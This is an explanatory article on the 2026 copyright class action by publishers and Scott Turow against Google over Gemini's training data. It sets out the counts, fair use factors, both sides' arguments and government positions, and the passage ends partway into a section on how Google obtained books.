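# The publishers' and Scott Turow's copyright suit against Google over Gemini's training

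## The lawsuit and the copyright rules it turns on

*Hachette Book Group v. Google* is an American copyright case about the text that Google used to build Gemini, its family of artificial intelligence models. Three publishers, the novelist Scott Turow and Turow's company filed it on 10 July 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York (No. 26-cv-5870). They allege that Google copied millions of books and journal articles without permission, trained its models on the copies, and now offers a service whose output substitutes for the originals. The central legal question is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying.

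As of 8 October 2026, no court had ruled on the merits. Judge Loretta Preska heard argument that day on Google's request to move the case to California and reserved her decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026). The hearing did not address the allegations. The filings that the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World had recorded over the summer also concerned procedure. The account of Google's conduct therefore rests, for now, on the plaintiffs' complaint, Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). The plaintiffs plead everything beyond their own affairs "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but cannot yet vouch for it first-hand.

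### The parties and the models

Hachette publishes books for general readers under imprints that include Little, Brown, Grand Central, Basic Books and the Moon travel guides. Cengage makes textbooks and digital course material. Elsevier publishes scientific and medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *Cell*, and sells access to its articles through ScienceDirect, a subscription database. Turow, once a practising lawyer, writes legal thrillers set in the fictional Kindle County, the best known of which is *Presumed Innocent*. The fifth plaintiff, S.C.R.I.B.E., Inc., owns the copyrights in all of Turow's published books, and Turow is its president.

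The plaintiffs list 17 titles to represent the millions of works they say Google copied. They include Peter Brown's children's novel *The Wild Robot*, N.K. Jemisin's fantasy *The Fifth Season*, N. Gregory Mankiw's *Principles of Economics*, a barbering manual and a journal article on liver tumours. The variety matters to a fair use defence because a court can reach different conclusions about a novel and a research paper.

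Google LLC is the only defendant. The plaintiffs define the models at issue as every version and relative of LaMDA, PaLM, Bard and Gemini. LaMDA, from 2021, was an early Google model for dialogue, and PaLM and PaLM 2 came after it. Bard was the earlier name of the Gemini chatbot. Google unveiled the first model under the Gemini name in December 2023. The plaintiffs also name products that use these models, including Search, Gmail, Docs, Chrome and YouTube, and reserve the right to add others.

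This broad definition matters for what the plaintiffs can prove. Google published a fair amount about LaMDA's training data, including the number of documents (2.97 billion). The plaintiffs allege that in early 2023 Google's head of AI told staff to stop sharing such information. The public record is therefore most complete for the oldest models, and the plaintiffs have to infer what the newer ones were trained on from Google's earlier disclosures.

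### How training works and where it makes copies

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time by estimating which fragment is likely to come next. Developers derive the rules for those estimates from a very large body of existing text instead of writing them by hand. This process has several stages, and copyright law is relevant to each stage at which somebody makes a copy.

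Training starts with collecting text, and collecting digital text means copying it. A developer creates a new file when it downloads an archive of web pages or moves a book from a service's database into a store of training material. The plaintiffs allege that Google did both. They say it took works that publishers had supplied to Google Books, Google Play Books and Google Scholar for search or sale. They also say it downloaded Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, and filtered it into a smaller training collection called C4. Common Crawl publishes a new release every month, and the plaintiffs count each download as a new set of copies.

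Engineers then clean the collected text by removing duplicates, error messages, menus and other material of little use for training. The plaintiffs allege that at this stage Google deliberately removed copyright management information to hide where the text came from. This information is the author's name, the copyright notice, the owner and the publication details, which usually appear at the front or back of a book.

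Next, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "court" may be a single token, while "hemangioendothelioma", from the title of one of the Elsevier articles, would probably be split into several. Each token has a number, so a novel becomes a sequence of numbers in the same order as the words.

In the last stage, the training program loads stretches of tokens into memory and has the model assign a probability to every token that might come next. It compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next in the original. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the many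 numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to reduce the error. After a vast number of these adjustments, the parameters hold statistical patterns of the text.

The plaintiffs say Google also copies works in these later stages, when it loads them from long-term storage into memory and converts the text into tokens, and that it does so again whenever it builds a new version. They quote the US Patent and Trademark Office, which said that training "almost by definition" involves reproducing whole works or large parts of them.

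Deleting the training text after a model is finished does not change the infringement analysis, in the view of the US Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, highlights this point from the Office's report on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025). The Office issued the report in May 2025 as a pre-publication version, and its opinion does not bind judges.

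### The four counts

A count is a separate legal claim within one lawsuit. Each of the plaintiffs' counts covers a different part of the process.

| Count | What the plaintiffs allege Google did | Stage | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Copied works out of Google Books and other Google services | Collecting | Reproduction right |
| II | Downloaded scraped web pages containing their works | Collecting | Reproduction right |
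| III | Copied the works again while developing and training the models | Processing and training | Reproduction right |
| IV | Removed or altered copyright management information | Cleaning | Digital Millennium Copyright Act |

The reproduction right, the first right listed in section 106 of the Copyright Act, is the copyright owner's exclusive right to make copies of a work. A person can infringe it without selling the copy or showing it to anyone. A firm that scans a whole textbook onto its server has made a copy even if no employee ever opens the file, and it needs the owner's permission or an exception in the statute.

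That explains why Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs treat gathering text separately from using it. They argue that the first two kinds of copying infringe "regardless of any subsequent use of those copies in model training". If a judge accepts this distinction, Google could win on training and still lose on how it obtained the books. If the judge instead treats gathering as the first step of training, with the same purpose, the first three counts are more likely to succeed or fail together. Earlier rulings on AI training differ on this point.

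The three infringement counts cover only the copying that went into the models, not Gemini's output. The complaint does include many pages of output, among them a passage that follows Mankiw's textbook almost word for word and a short excerpt from a sequel to *Presumed Innocent* that, the plaintiffs say, ran to nearly 23,000 words. The plaintiffs use this output as evidence that the models retained their text and that the copying damages their sales, which matters a good deal to fair use.

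Count IV, under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, depends on Google's state of mind, unlike a claim of copyright infringement, where wilfulness may only increase what the infringer has to pay. The plaintiffs must show that Google intentionally removed copyright management information and knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. That would be hard to prove if a filter dropped copyright pages along with other boilerplate only to tidy the text.

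### What the plaintiffs want from the court

The plaintiffs ask for a jury trial, a ruling that Google broke both statutes, and an injunction to stop it from continuing. For the copying, they want either statutory damages or their actual losses plus Google's profits from the infringement. Statutory damages are a sum per work, within limits set by law, that requires no proof of actual loss. The plaintiffs also seek separate damages for the missing copyright information, as well as legal fees and interest.

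The plaintiffs make two further requests that concern Google's operations. In one, they ask for an accounting of Gemini's training. Google would have to identify the books and other copyrighted works it trained its models on, explain how it collected, copied, processed and encoded them, and name any outside parties it hired to collect or license material. It would also have to describe the models' known capabilities. The plaintiffs concede that they do not yet know which works Google copied, how often, or where it kept the copies. They may learn much of this before any judgment, during discovery, when each side in an American lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence.

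The other request is that Google destroy all infringing copies of the works under the court's supervision and then file a sworn report on how it did so. The request does not mention the models. It could cover a model only if parameters from which a program can reproduce a text count as a copy of that text, which is legally unsettled.

The plaintiffs seek all of this for other copyright owners as well as for themselves. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group with the same grievance, and the outcome binds every member who has not opted out. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge must certify the class, and can do so only if its members are too numerous to join the case individually, they share questions of law or fact, and the named plaintiffs have claims typical of the class and would represent it fairly. If the class seeks damages,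 the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be a better way to resolve the dispute than the alternatives.

Judge Preska has not yet decided whether to certify the class, which is why the Association of American Publishers called the suit a "putative" class action in *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Google*. The proposed class covers owners of registered copyrights in works that Google copied without authorisation, limited to books with an ISBN and journal articles with a standard identifier. Certification would expose Google to claims over perhaps millions of works instead of a short list.

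### Fair use and its four factors

The rights in section 106 have limits, and CALI's *Fair Use*, a chapter in a free copyright casebook, describes fair use as the most litigated of them. Section 107 of the same Act, headed *Limitations on exclusive rights*, provides that fair use of a work for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching or research is not an infringement. Other purposes can also qualify. A judge considers four factors in each case, and because fair use is a defence, Google would have to prove it.

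The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. A critic who quotes a paragraph of a novel to show why the dialogue fails is using it for a new purpose, unlike a magazine that prints the same paragraph to entertain its readers. Lawyers call the critic's use transformative, which weighs towards fair use, while a commercial motive tends to weigh against it. In the Gemini case, the two sides will argue over whether extracting statistical patterns from a book is a new purpose or whether, as the plaintiffs contend, Google used the writing for the expression that makes it valuable.

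The second factor is the nature of the copyrighted work. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts, so copying a page of a chemistry handbook is easier to defend than copying a page of a short story. Of the sample works, Jemisin's novel gets the strongest protection under this factor, and Elsevier's article on liver tumours gets considerably less.

The third factor is the amount taken, measured by importance as well as length. According to Nova Southeastern University's copyright guidance, courts have accepted the use of an entire work, but have also refused to excuse the copying of as few as 300 words from a book of several hundred pages. Even a short extract may not be excused if it is the "heart" of the book, the part people would have paid to read. Training normally uses whole works, so the quantity alone is unlikely to help Google, which would need to show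 that its purpose required copying them in full.

The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the original. Emory Libraries' *Fair Use* gives the example of workbooks, which publishers produce specifically for schools. A teacher who photocopies one for the whole class replaces the sales the publisher made it for. Copyright Alliance's *What Is Fair Use*, from a group that advocates for copyright owners, adds that the factor covers potential markets as well as existing ones, and ranks it with the first factor as one of the most important. Most of the plaintiffs' evidence of harm concerns this factor, including readers who might accept a Gemini summary in place of the book, the many AI-written books on sale, and licence fees that Google never paid.

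Judges weigh the factors against one another rather than counting them, so two courts can disagree about similar copying. The defence also does not apply equally to all four counts. Section 107 excuses what would otherwise infringe an owner's rights under section 106, but the claim about missing copyright notices rests on a different section. Google could still invoke fair use indirectly against that claim, because the plaintiffs must tie the removal of the notices to an infringement, and fair use is not infringement.

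## The case made by the publishers and Scott Turow

The plaintiffs say Google knew it could not build a good language model without well-written books and articles, and could have bought licences for them. Instead, they say, it copied the works in secret and now sells a product that competes with them. The plaintiffs present this as a series of business decisions because they expect Google to plead fair use. Google's purpose looks less transformative if it wanted the works for the quality of their writing, and the harm to the market looks greater if it passed over licences and then built a rival product.

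### Why Google wanted books

Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs say that AI developers and their investors came to believe that more training text would produce more commercially successful models. They say that Google felt this pressure acutely after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that its executives declared a "Code Red to focus on AI".

The plaintiffs say books offered something that text from the open web, though plentiful, lacked. They explained this more fully in *Elsevier v. Meta*, a suit over Meta's Llama models that five publishers, Turow and his company filed in May 2026. The Association of American Publishers printed the relevant passage in *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Meta and Zuckerberg*. The plaintiffs argued that because books are long, coherent, consistently structured and professionally edited, a model can learn from them how to develop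 a character over time or organise material across chapters. They said journal articles offer similar advantages, along with specialist knowledge that other experts have checked. In the Gemini complaint, the plaintiffs add that readers preferred the output of models trained on copyrighted books to that of models trained on more general text.

The plaintiffs' most direct evidence that Google needed copyrighted books comes from what they describe as the company's internal documents. According to one, training with only public domain books "resulted in lower performance on several benchmarks", the standard tests that developers use to compare models. (Public domain works are those that copyright no longer protects, which in the United States include books published before 1931.) The plaintiffs say Google's AI teams therefore chose copyrighted books. Another document describes a team as "keen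 to get access to high volume/high quality books asap".

These statements would help the plaintiffs considerably if the full documents confirmed them. The plaintiffs have published only fragments, without dates, the names of the benchmarks or the size of the drop in performance. The "asap" message shows that a team wanted books urgently, but a team that intended to buy them could have written the same thing.

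It is also unclear what the copyrighted books contributed. Copyright does not protect facts, and lower scores could reflect the lack of modern medicine and current usage in books from before 1931, as well as the lack of modern prose. To show that developers want the writing itself, the plaintiffs quote a ruling from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an authors' class action against the company that makes the Claude models. The judge observed that Anthropic had sought out books by well-regarded authors for their facts and analysis, but above all for "good writing".

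That ruling only partly helps the plaintiffs. The same judge, William Alsup, called Anthropic's use of books for training "exceedingly transformative", according to Michigan Public's *Scott Turow's latest real-life legal thriller*. A court could therefore accept that Google wanted good prose and still excuse the training. Google could even use the evidence of need to argue that only whole, modern books would have served its purpose.

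### The decision not to pay

The plaintiffs say Google could have got what it needed lawfully, because authorised copies were on sale and AI companies, including Google, were already buying licences to train on text. Maria Pallante, the president of the Association of American Publishers, also argued for licensing in January 2026, when Hachette and Cengage asked to join an older class action against Google in California. In the association's *Publishers Move to Intervene in Class Action Suit Against Google*, she wrote that the works "did not spring out of thin air" and that a creative industry had developed and financed them. She said it was understandable that technology companies might need such works, but that this "should point to a licensing conversation, not a rationalization".

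To explain why Google did not have that conversation, the plaintiffs quote a remark they attribute to Gemini's lead engineer: "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess." They take this to mean that Google saw no point in paying for books that publishers had already supplied to its limited-use services (Google Books, Google Play Books and Google Scholar), even though its own staff had warned that using some of them was legally risky. This is the main reason they call the infringement wilful.

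The remark is damaging, but the plaintiffs quote it without its context, and it does not identify the data. A company may also decline to pay because it sincerely believes the law does not require it to. The plaintiffs quote nothing from Google as direct as what the publishers allege in their suit against Meta. They say a Meta employee warned that licensing even one book would weaken the company's fair use strategy, which suggests that Meta made its choice with litigation in mind.

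Some observers in the book trade think Google is most vulnerable over its use of these files. Cader (2026), in *Publishers File Novel, Winnable AI Suit*, wrote in the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch that the claim has a new legal basis. He argued that if the facts hold up, the copying would fall "outside of any conceivable Fair Use defense". The law doesn't support that much confidence, since a judge might not treat collecting the books separately from training on them.

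The plaintiffs say that Google's unpaid copying cost them money before Gemini produced any text. They say they lost sales because Google used unauthorised copies when it could have bought authorised ones. Those losses are probably modest, since Google would have needed only one copy of each title, it already had the files that publishers had supplied, and buying a book does not normally include permission to reproduce it. Lost licence fees could be far larger. The plaintiffs warn that if other developers follow Google's example, it will be the "death knell" of the market for training licences.

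### How Gemini competes with the books

The plaintiffs call Gemini "an infinite substitution machine" and say it takes readers from their works in five ways. They say it reproduces passages almost word for word, summarises books in enough detail that a reader may not buy them, and imitates particular titles. It also generates sequels and study guides, which only the copyright owner may make or authorise, and helps people fill the market with new books that need not resemble any one original. According to the plaintiffs, Gemini can write a 100-page murder mystery in 20 minutes for 39 cents.

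Some journal publishers now sell their own AI tools, built on peer-reviewed articles and other licensed material. The plaintiffs argue that Gemini competes with these tools as well as with books, because a researcher who gets a convincing answer from Gemini, even one with invented data or citations, will not subscribe to one of the tools.

The infringement counts do not cover this output, so the plaintiffs have to connect it to the copying. They argue that generative models "are not creative" and can only produce text from patterns in their training material. On this view, Gemini can write a passable mystery only because Google copied mysteries. The connection is clearest when the output repeats a particular book, and weaker for a generic mystery, because Gemini might have written much the same story without any one of the novels in its training data.

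The plaintiffs also blame Google for failing to limit the damage. Google's published AI principles include "respecting intellectual property rights", but the plaintiffs say its safeguards do not stop Gemini from producing substitutes. They allege that Gemini answers requests for copyrighted works with encouragement, such as "That's a fantastic idea!", and suggests how to ask for more.

The plaintiffs say Google has profited enormously. In October 2025, its parent company, Alphabet, reported quarterly revenue of $100 billion for the first time and more than 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app. The revenue figure covers all of Alphabet's businesses, including advertising, and the plaintiffs do not estimate how much of it came from Gemini or from their books.

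### What publishers invest and why they want control

These claims rest on an argument about why copyright exists. A publisher spends most of its money on a book before anyone can buy it. It pays the author an advance and employs editors, designers, lawyers, and marketing and sales staff without knowing whether the book will earn the money back. The reproduction right gives it a chance to recover that money. Without that right, a competitor could wait to see which books succeeded and copy only those, at almost no cost.

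The plaintiffs say this reasoning applies not only to the original edition but also to new uses of a work, most recently AI training. A novel may first appear in print and later earn money as an ebook or audiobook. A textbook can also lead to sales of solutions manuals and online courses, which students often buy once an instructor has assigned the book. Journal publishers sell universities and companies access to collections of articles, on terms meant to prevent uses that would replace a subscription. Publishers did not foresee all of these markets when they acquired the works, but they count on being able to charge for them.

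The plaintiffs also insist on the right to refuse a license. The publisher of a travel guide might license it to a company that makes a search tool but not to one whose product writes travel guides. If Google can train on the guide without asking, the publisher loses that choice as well as the fee. This is why the plaintiffs complain that Google denied them the chance to set conditions or require credit for the author.

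The plaintiffs predict that, over time, authors would have less reason to write and publishers less reason to invest. This prediction is economically plausible and appeals to the purpose of copyright law, but the plaintiffs do not cite any fall in advances or in the number of new titles. The size of the effect would also depend on how much publishers could expect to earn from training licences, which may be a great deal for a large journal archive and very little for a single novel.

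### Why they say the case is not about AI itself

The plaintiffs write that they object to the "greedy and irresponsible deployment" of AI technologies, and that the facts are "not a referendum" on the technologies themselves. They used the same words in their suit against Meta, and the publishers' executives made a similar argument when that suit was filed. Youngsuk Chi, Elsevier's chairman, said the company believed "deeply in the promise of AI". Michael Hansen, Cengage's chief executive, welcomed AI's potential to deliver personalised learning. Both argued that the technology should develop in ways that protect the people who create and pay for the material.

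This position has a practical advantage in court. A judge may hesitate to restrict a technology that hundreds of millions of people use, but requiring a very rich company to pay for its materials is a familiar remedy. Pallante has also accused technology companies of seeking to exempt themselves from permission rules that other businesses have followed for decades.

The distinction between conduct and technology fits some parts of the case better than others. If Google had licensed every book, novelists would have been compensated and had a say in the terms, but they would still have to compete with Gemini, which could still write a murder mystery for 39 cents. To that extent, the plaintiffs object to what the technology does as well as to how Google obtained its training material.

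### Why authors and publishers are suing together

Turow is a former president of the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation. His best-known statement on AI training accompanied the Meta suit and concerns Meta, not Google. Borrowing a phrase from the journalist Alex Reisner, he said AI's bold future had been "created with stolen words". He found it even more shameful that one of the world's richest corporations was responsible. The plaintiffs make much the same accusation against Google.

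Turow was concerned about copyright long before Gemini. In April 2013 he published "The Slow Death of the American Author" in the *New York Times*, an essay that Currier excerpted on a copyright blog. Turow pointed out that authorship is one of the few professions the US Constitution directly protects, through a clause that allows Congress to secure authors' rights for a limited time to promote progress. The Gemini complaint's argument about incentives rests on the same idea.

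Authors and publishers often have rights in the same book. The complaint lists Turow's novel *Innocent* among both his works and Hachette's. His company owns the copyright, while Hachette claims rights as the publisher. If only one of them sued, Google could argue that someone else was entitled to some of the money. Google had already objected to including publishers in the proposed class in the California case, arguing partly that they would complicate relations within it.

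The Association responded that publishers should take part directly. Pallante said they were "uniquely positioned" to deal with many of the legal and factual questions. Publishers do keep the contracts and sales records that a court would need to establish ownership and loss. The Association also cited the success of authors and publishers in *Bartz*, according to a *Publishers Weekly* report quoted in *Hachette and Cengage have asked permission to join a class action lawsuit* (Stephen's Lighthouse, 2026). That case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, or roughly $3,100 for each of nearly half a million books. WGCU's *Authors weigh in on $1.5 billion Anthropic AI copyright settlement* (2026) notes that Turow was among the recipients.

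*Bartz* is a good precedent for cooperation but less useful for the claim that training itself infringes copyright, because Anthropic settled after Alsup had ruled in its favour on training and against it on its use of pirated books. In July 2026 the publishers and Turow filed their own suit against Google instead of relying on the California case. The Association of American Publishers said they did so to preserve important claims outside the class proposed there.

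## The case made by Google and other defenders of AI training

Google has not yet answered the publishers' allegations on the merits, and it had not commented when The Next Web's *Publishers sue Google over Gemini AI training* appeared. In policy papers and in filings in other cases, Google has generally argued that training is fair use because a model learns from writing without passing that writing on to readers. The US Department of Justice has made the same argument in much more detail, and some copyright scholars and digital rights advocates agree for their own reasons.

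### What Google has told the courts

Google first mentioned the Gemini suit in court on 14 July 2026, four days after the publishers filed it. Hachette and Cengage had just asked to withdraw their request to join the California case. Google (2026) called that request "gamesmanship", asked the judge to make the publishers pay what Google had spent opposing it, and said it would address the new suit "in due course". Google then wrote to Judge Preska on 4 August about moving the suit to California, according to PayAuthors.

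Google's earlier *Opposition to Publishers' Motion to Intervene* (2026), from January, gives a better idea of how the company might defend itself. In it, Google questioned whether the publishers owned the copyrights they wanted to assert. It pointed out that the registration for Mankiw's *Principles of Economics* named Mankiw, not Cengage, and that the registrations for all five of Hachette's chosen books named someone else as owner. The publishers responded with declarations tracing their rights. A registration in an author's name does not defeat a publisher's claim, since American law also lets the holder of an exclusive licence sue over the right it holds. But Google could insist that the publishers prove their rights to each book.

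Google also objected that the publishers wanted to sue over the mere "downloading" and "sourcing" of works, including works Google never used for training. A judge had already ruled that such claims were outside the California case. The objection was procedural, and Google did not argue that such copying was lawful, so its brief provides little indication of how it might answer the first two counts in New York.

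### Training as a form of analysis

Google's fullest recent statement on copyright is a page in its June 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (Google, 2026). Walker (2026), the company's president of global affairs, presented the paper in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Google describes training on publicly available web data as "a transformative, non-expressive use" and compares it to an art student taking inspiration from a walk through a gallery.

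The term "non-expressive use" comes from copyright scholarship. Sag (2026) notes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that he and other scholars have defended the principle for well over a decade. The idea is that copyright gives authors control over who can enjoy their expression, and a copy that only a machine processes does not interfere with that control if it never conveys the expression to a reader. A search engine, for example, copies a web page to record which words it contains and where. On this view, training is a more elaborate kind of indexing, in which a program processes a novel to adjust a model's parameters and nobody reads the copy.

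The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models. The department filed the brief on 1 September in the litigation that the *New York Times*, book authors and others have brought against OpenAI. It argued that a model uses text to learn "statistical patterns", including vocabulary, syntax and knowledge, whereas an author writes to entertain or educate people. It gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. Didion is a better comparison than the gallery visitor because she made copies, but a teenager typing out stories is still very different from a company copying millions of books for a commercial product.

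The plaintiffs' best reply is that Google wanted these books for their expression, and that Gemini sometimes gives the expression back to readers.

Google has publicly defended AI training in general, but not the particular copying that the plaintiffs allege in their first count. On a page about its partnerships, Google says it trains "primarily on publicly available, crawlable data from the web", such as blog posts and public forums. "Primarily" allows for other sources, and the files that publishers supplied to Google Books are not web data.

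### Why copying a whole book might be fair

Defenders of training argue that courts should judge the third fair use factor, the amount taken, by how much of a work reaches the public, not by how much the developer copies. They rely on the Google Books ruling, in which the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan whole books for a search tool that displayed only snippets. The U.S. Department of Justice reasons that training shows the public even less than those snippets did, because training by itself shows them nothing.

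The department also relies on *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision. Google had copied part of the Java programming interface so that programmers could use their existing skills on its phone software, and the Court held that this was fair use. The decision supports the argument that exact copying can serve a new purpose. It gives less support on the amount copied, since Google took only about 0.4% of the interface, and on the type of work, since computer code is more functional than a novel or a textbook.

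Rights holders answer with another Supreme Court decision, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, from 2023. After Google and other AI developers sent comments to the US Copyright Office's AI inquiry that year, the Copyright Alliance's *Reply Comments* (2023) objected that such submissions ignored *Warhol*, under which a transformative purpose does not by itself decide the fair use question, or even the first factor. The Justice Department also cites *Warhol*, for the principle that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The plaintiffs can accept that principle and still argue that Google's purpose was to sell a competing source of reading material.

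### Facts, ideas and style

Because copyright does not protect facts or genres, Turow cannot stop other novelists from writing about a prosecutor accused of murder, and Elsevier cannot stop a doctor from repeating a finding published in *The Lancet*. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes an appeals court's remark that no poet can claim copyright in "the form of a sonnet or a limerick". If a model retains mostly facts, grammar and the conventions of a genre, then copyright does not protect most of what it retains.

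Google has argued in a court submission that "merely providing information about a copyrighted book" is not infringement, according to CoinGeek's *Google asks court to dismiss AI data scraping class action*.

In its white paper, Google concludes that copyright disputes should focus on whether a particular output copies an existing work, "regardless of how it was created". The company says technical safeguards can help prevent copying, but it does not want automated filters to judge whether something is "too similar" to an earlier work. It would rather handle such cases through notices from rights holders, followed by removal. Elsewhere, Google describes filters that help prevent models from "exactly replicating training data".

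These measures would do little to stop much of the output the plaintiffs complain of. A filter for exact matches can miss a detailed summary or an unauthorised sequel, and a publisher cannot send a notice about text it has never seen because it appeared in a stranger's private chat. The plaintiffs can also reply that they are suing over copies Google made before Gemini produced anything.

### Which losses count

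Defenders of training accept that AI may cost some authors sales, but deny that copyright protects against every such loss. The U.S. Department of Justice says the fourth fair use factor depends on whether the defendant's use provides a significant substitute for the author's own expression. On this view, a reader who chooses a Gemini mystery over *Presumed Innocent* may cost Turow a sale, but the loss is ordinary competition if the mystery borrows none of his protected writing.

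The department therefore rejects the theory of market dilution, which a California judge discussed in *Kadrey v. Meta*. It calls his analysis "deeply flawed" because he treated training and later output as a single use. In its view, a court should examine each use separately, and training puts nothing on the market. That August, technology industry groups took a similar position in another AI training case, to which they were not parties. *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026) argues that the dilution theory misreads fair use.

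Judging training separately from output could seriously damage the Gemini plaintiffs' case, because most of their evidence of harm concerns output, and much of it would then be irrelevant. The plaintiffs can reply that Google trained Gemini to generate text, so any sales lost to that text are an effect of the training.

The Justice Department applies its own distinction unevenly. It counts uses of finished models, such as translating, drafting scripts and editing articles, as evidence that training is transformative and benefits the public, but it excludes the models' output when it considers harm. A court could reasonably count both the benefits and the harms of output, or neither, but counting only the benefits is harder to justify.

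### Google's alternative to asking permission

Google argues that a general requirement to get permission would be impractical. In March 2025 it told the White House that fair use avoids "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Google stresses importance of fair use in comment to White House* (2025). Google also said that training on publicly available works has no significant impact on their owners. The plaintiffs respond that AI companies, including Google, already buy licences.

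Google lets website owners opt out of having their pages used in model development. To do so, they add a tag called Google-Extended to robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. A publisher can do this on its own site, but not on a site where somebody else has posted its book, because only the person who runs a site can add the tag.

Google also says it pays for "access to and delivery of" specialised material that is not public, including creative and educational content. On this account, Google is paying for access and does not need permission to train. That may explain the remark the plaintiffs attribute to Gemini's lead engineer about not doing deals for data Google already has. The plaintiffs can respond that books supplied for search or sale are also non-public, and that supplying a file for one purpose does not permit every other use of it.

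Google has also asked governments abroad to change the law. In its submission to a British consultation, Google (2025) supported an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, for any purpose unless rights holders opted out. Britain has no such exception for commercial developers, and Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026) reported that the government dropped its latest plan for one in March 2026. A Google executive complained that companies wanting to train models had to go to another country. The creative industries replied that developers should need permission everywhere, which would remove the advantage of moving.

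### The US government's position

Parts of the federal government have taken different positions on AI training. In May 2025 the Copyright Office took market dilution seriously in its report on training. In March 2026 the White House said in a policy framework that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", though its official position was still that courts should decide the question. The framework also asked Congress to consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that Congress was not to settle "when or whether such licensing is required".

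The September brief went further by urging a court to rule for an AI developer. Lowenstein Sandler's *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation* says it appears to be the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases. The brief surprised key agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*. In it, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that the Copyright Office's view on dilution deserved no deference and called the Office's reasoning "threadbare".

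The department argued partly on economic and military grounds. It said that the armed forces and intelligence services need advanced AI, and that licence fees would handicap American developers against foreign rivals who ignore US copyrights. It also warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees, which would leave them in control of the market. Because Google is one of the companies that could pay, this last argument does little to help its case.

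Judge Preska does not have to follow the brief, which the department filed with a different judge in the same New York court. But the department said its arguments apply to book authors and publishers in the OpenAI litigation, so Google can easily use them. They would help mainly with the third count, because the department addressed only the training stage and acknowledged that collecting the works may raise separate legal questions.

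### Defenders with other motives

Many defenders of AI training are not defending Google. *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), published by Techdirt, which has campaigned for strong fair use for decades, endorsed the Justice Department's conclusion but said the department had no credibility. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that workers have real reasons to fear automation. He argued that copyright is the wrong tool for addressing those fears, and that governments should instead manage the economic transition and protect workers directly. Turow and the publishers would answer that they want payment for copying, which is a traditional use of copyright.

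Sag supports the Justice Department on most points. He doubts that licensing could ever cover the trillions of tokens needed to train a leading model, but he sees a market developing for a few concentrated, valuable collections, such as the discussion site Reddit. Elsevier's journal archive seems to fit that description, so his objection is weaker against a large publisher than against the owners of millions of scattered web pages.

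In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, law professor Edward Lee traces training on large, varied datasets to university researchers, who found that more data improved their models. He wants courts judging companies' training to consider whether that academic work had a fair purpose. The plaintiffs can object that a commercial product is not research just because its method came from research. Lee (2025) also urged caution in testimony to the Senate, where he disagreed with the *Kadrey* judge on dilution and with the *Bartz* judge on pirated books.

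Universities have interests on both sides. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) describes researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who want to train AI systems on scholarly writing, and library staff who want to secure enough access for them. The institute's own publishing operations hope to earn money from outsiders who want the same material. A broad ruling for Google could make the research easier but weaken the publishers' bargaining position.

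Others accept training but object to how developers got the books. In a news story quoted by Currier (2023), Heidi Bond, a former law professor who writes romance novels as Courtney Milan, agreed that fair use includes "the right to learn from books". But she distinguished Google Books, which used legitimate library copies, from developers who relied on "outright piracy". Her distinction would count against Google if, as the plaintiffs allege, its web scrapes included text from pirate sites. It is harder to apply to files that publishers gave Google for another purpose.

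## Whether Google could train on books supplied for search and sale

Google held digital copies of millions of books before it built Gemini. It had made some by scanning library books without asking the copyright owners, and publishers had sent it others under contract. The plaintiffs' first count covers both kinds of copy, as well as journal articles. The two kinds raise different legal questions, because Google relies on fair use to keep the library scans and on permission to hold the publishers' files.

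### How books and articles reach Google

The scans come from the Library Project, which Google began in 2004. Libraries including those of Harvard, Oxford and the University of Michigan choose books from their collections. Google scans the pages, extracts the text with software and indexes the words. It had processed more than 20 million books by 2015, when the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found the project lawful in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* Most were non-fiction and out of print. Google keeps the page images, partly so that it can extract more accurate text as the software improves.

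Publishers supply files to Google Books through the Partner Program. On an archived page from 2008, Google named libraries and these partners as its two sources of books. Publishers that join let readers browse sample pages, which show more than the few lines available from a library scan. Self-published authors and authors whose rights have reverted to them can also join. Google has also invited publishers to "upgrade" books it had already scanned, so it may hold both a scan and a publisher's file of the same title.

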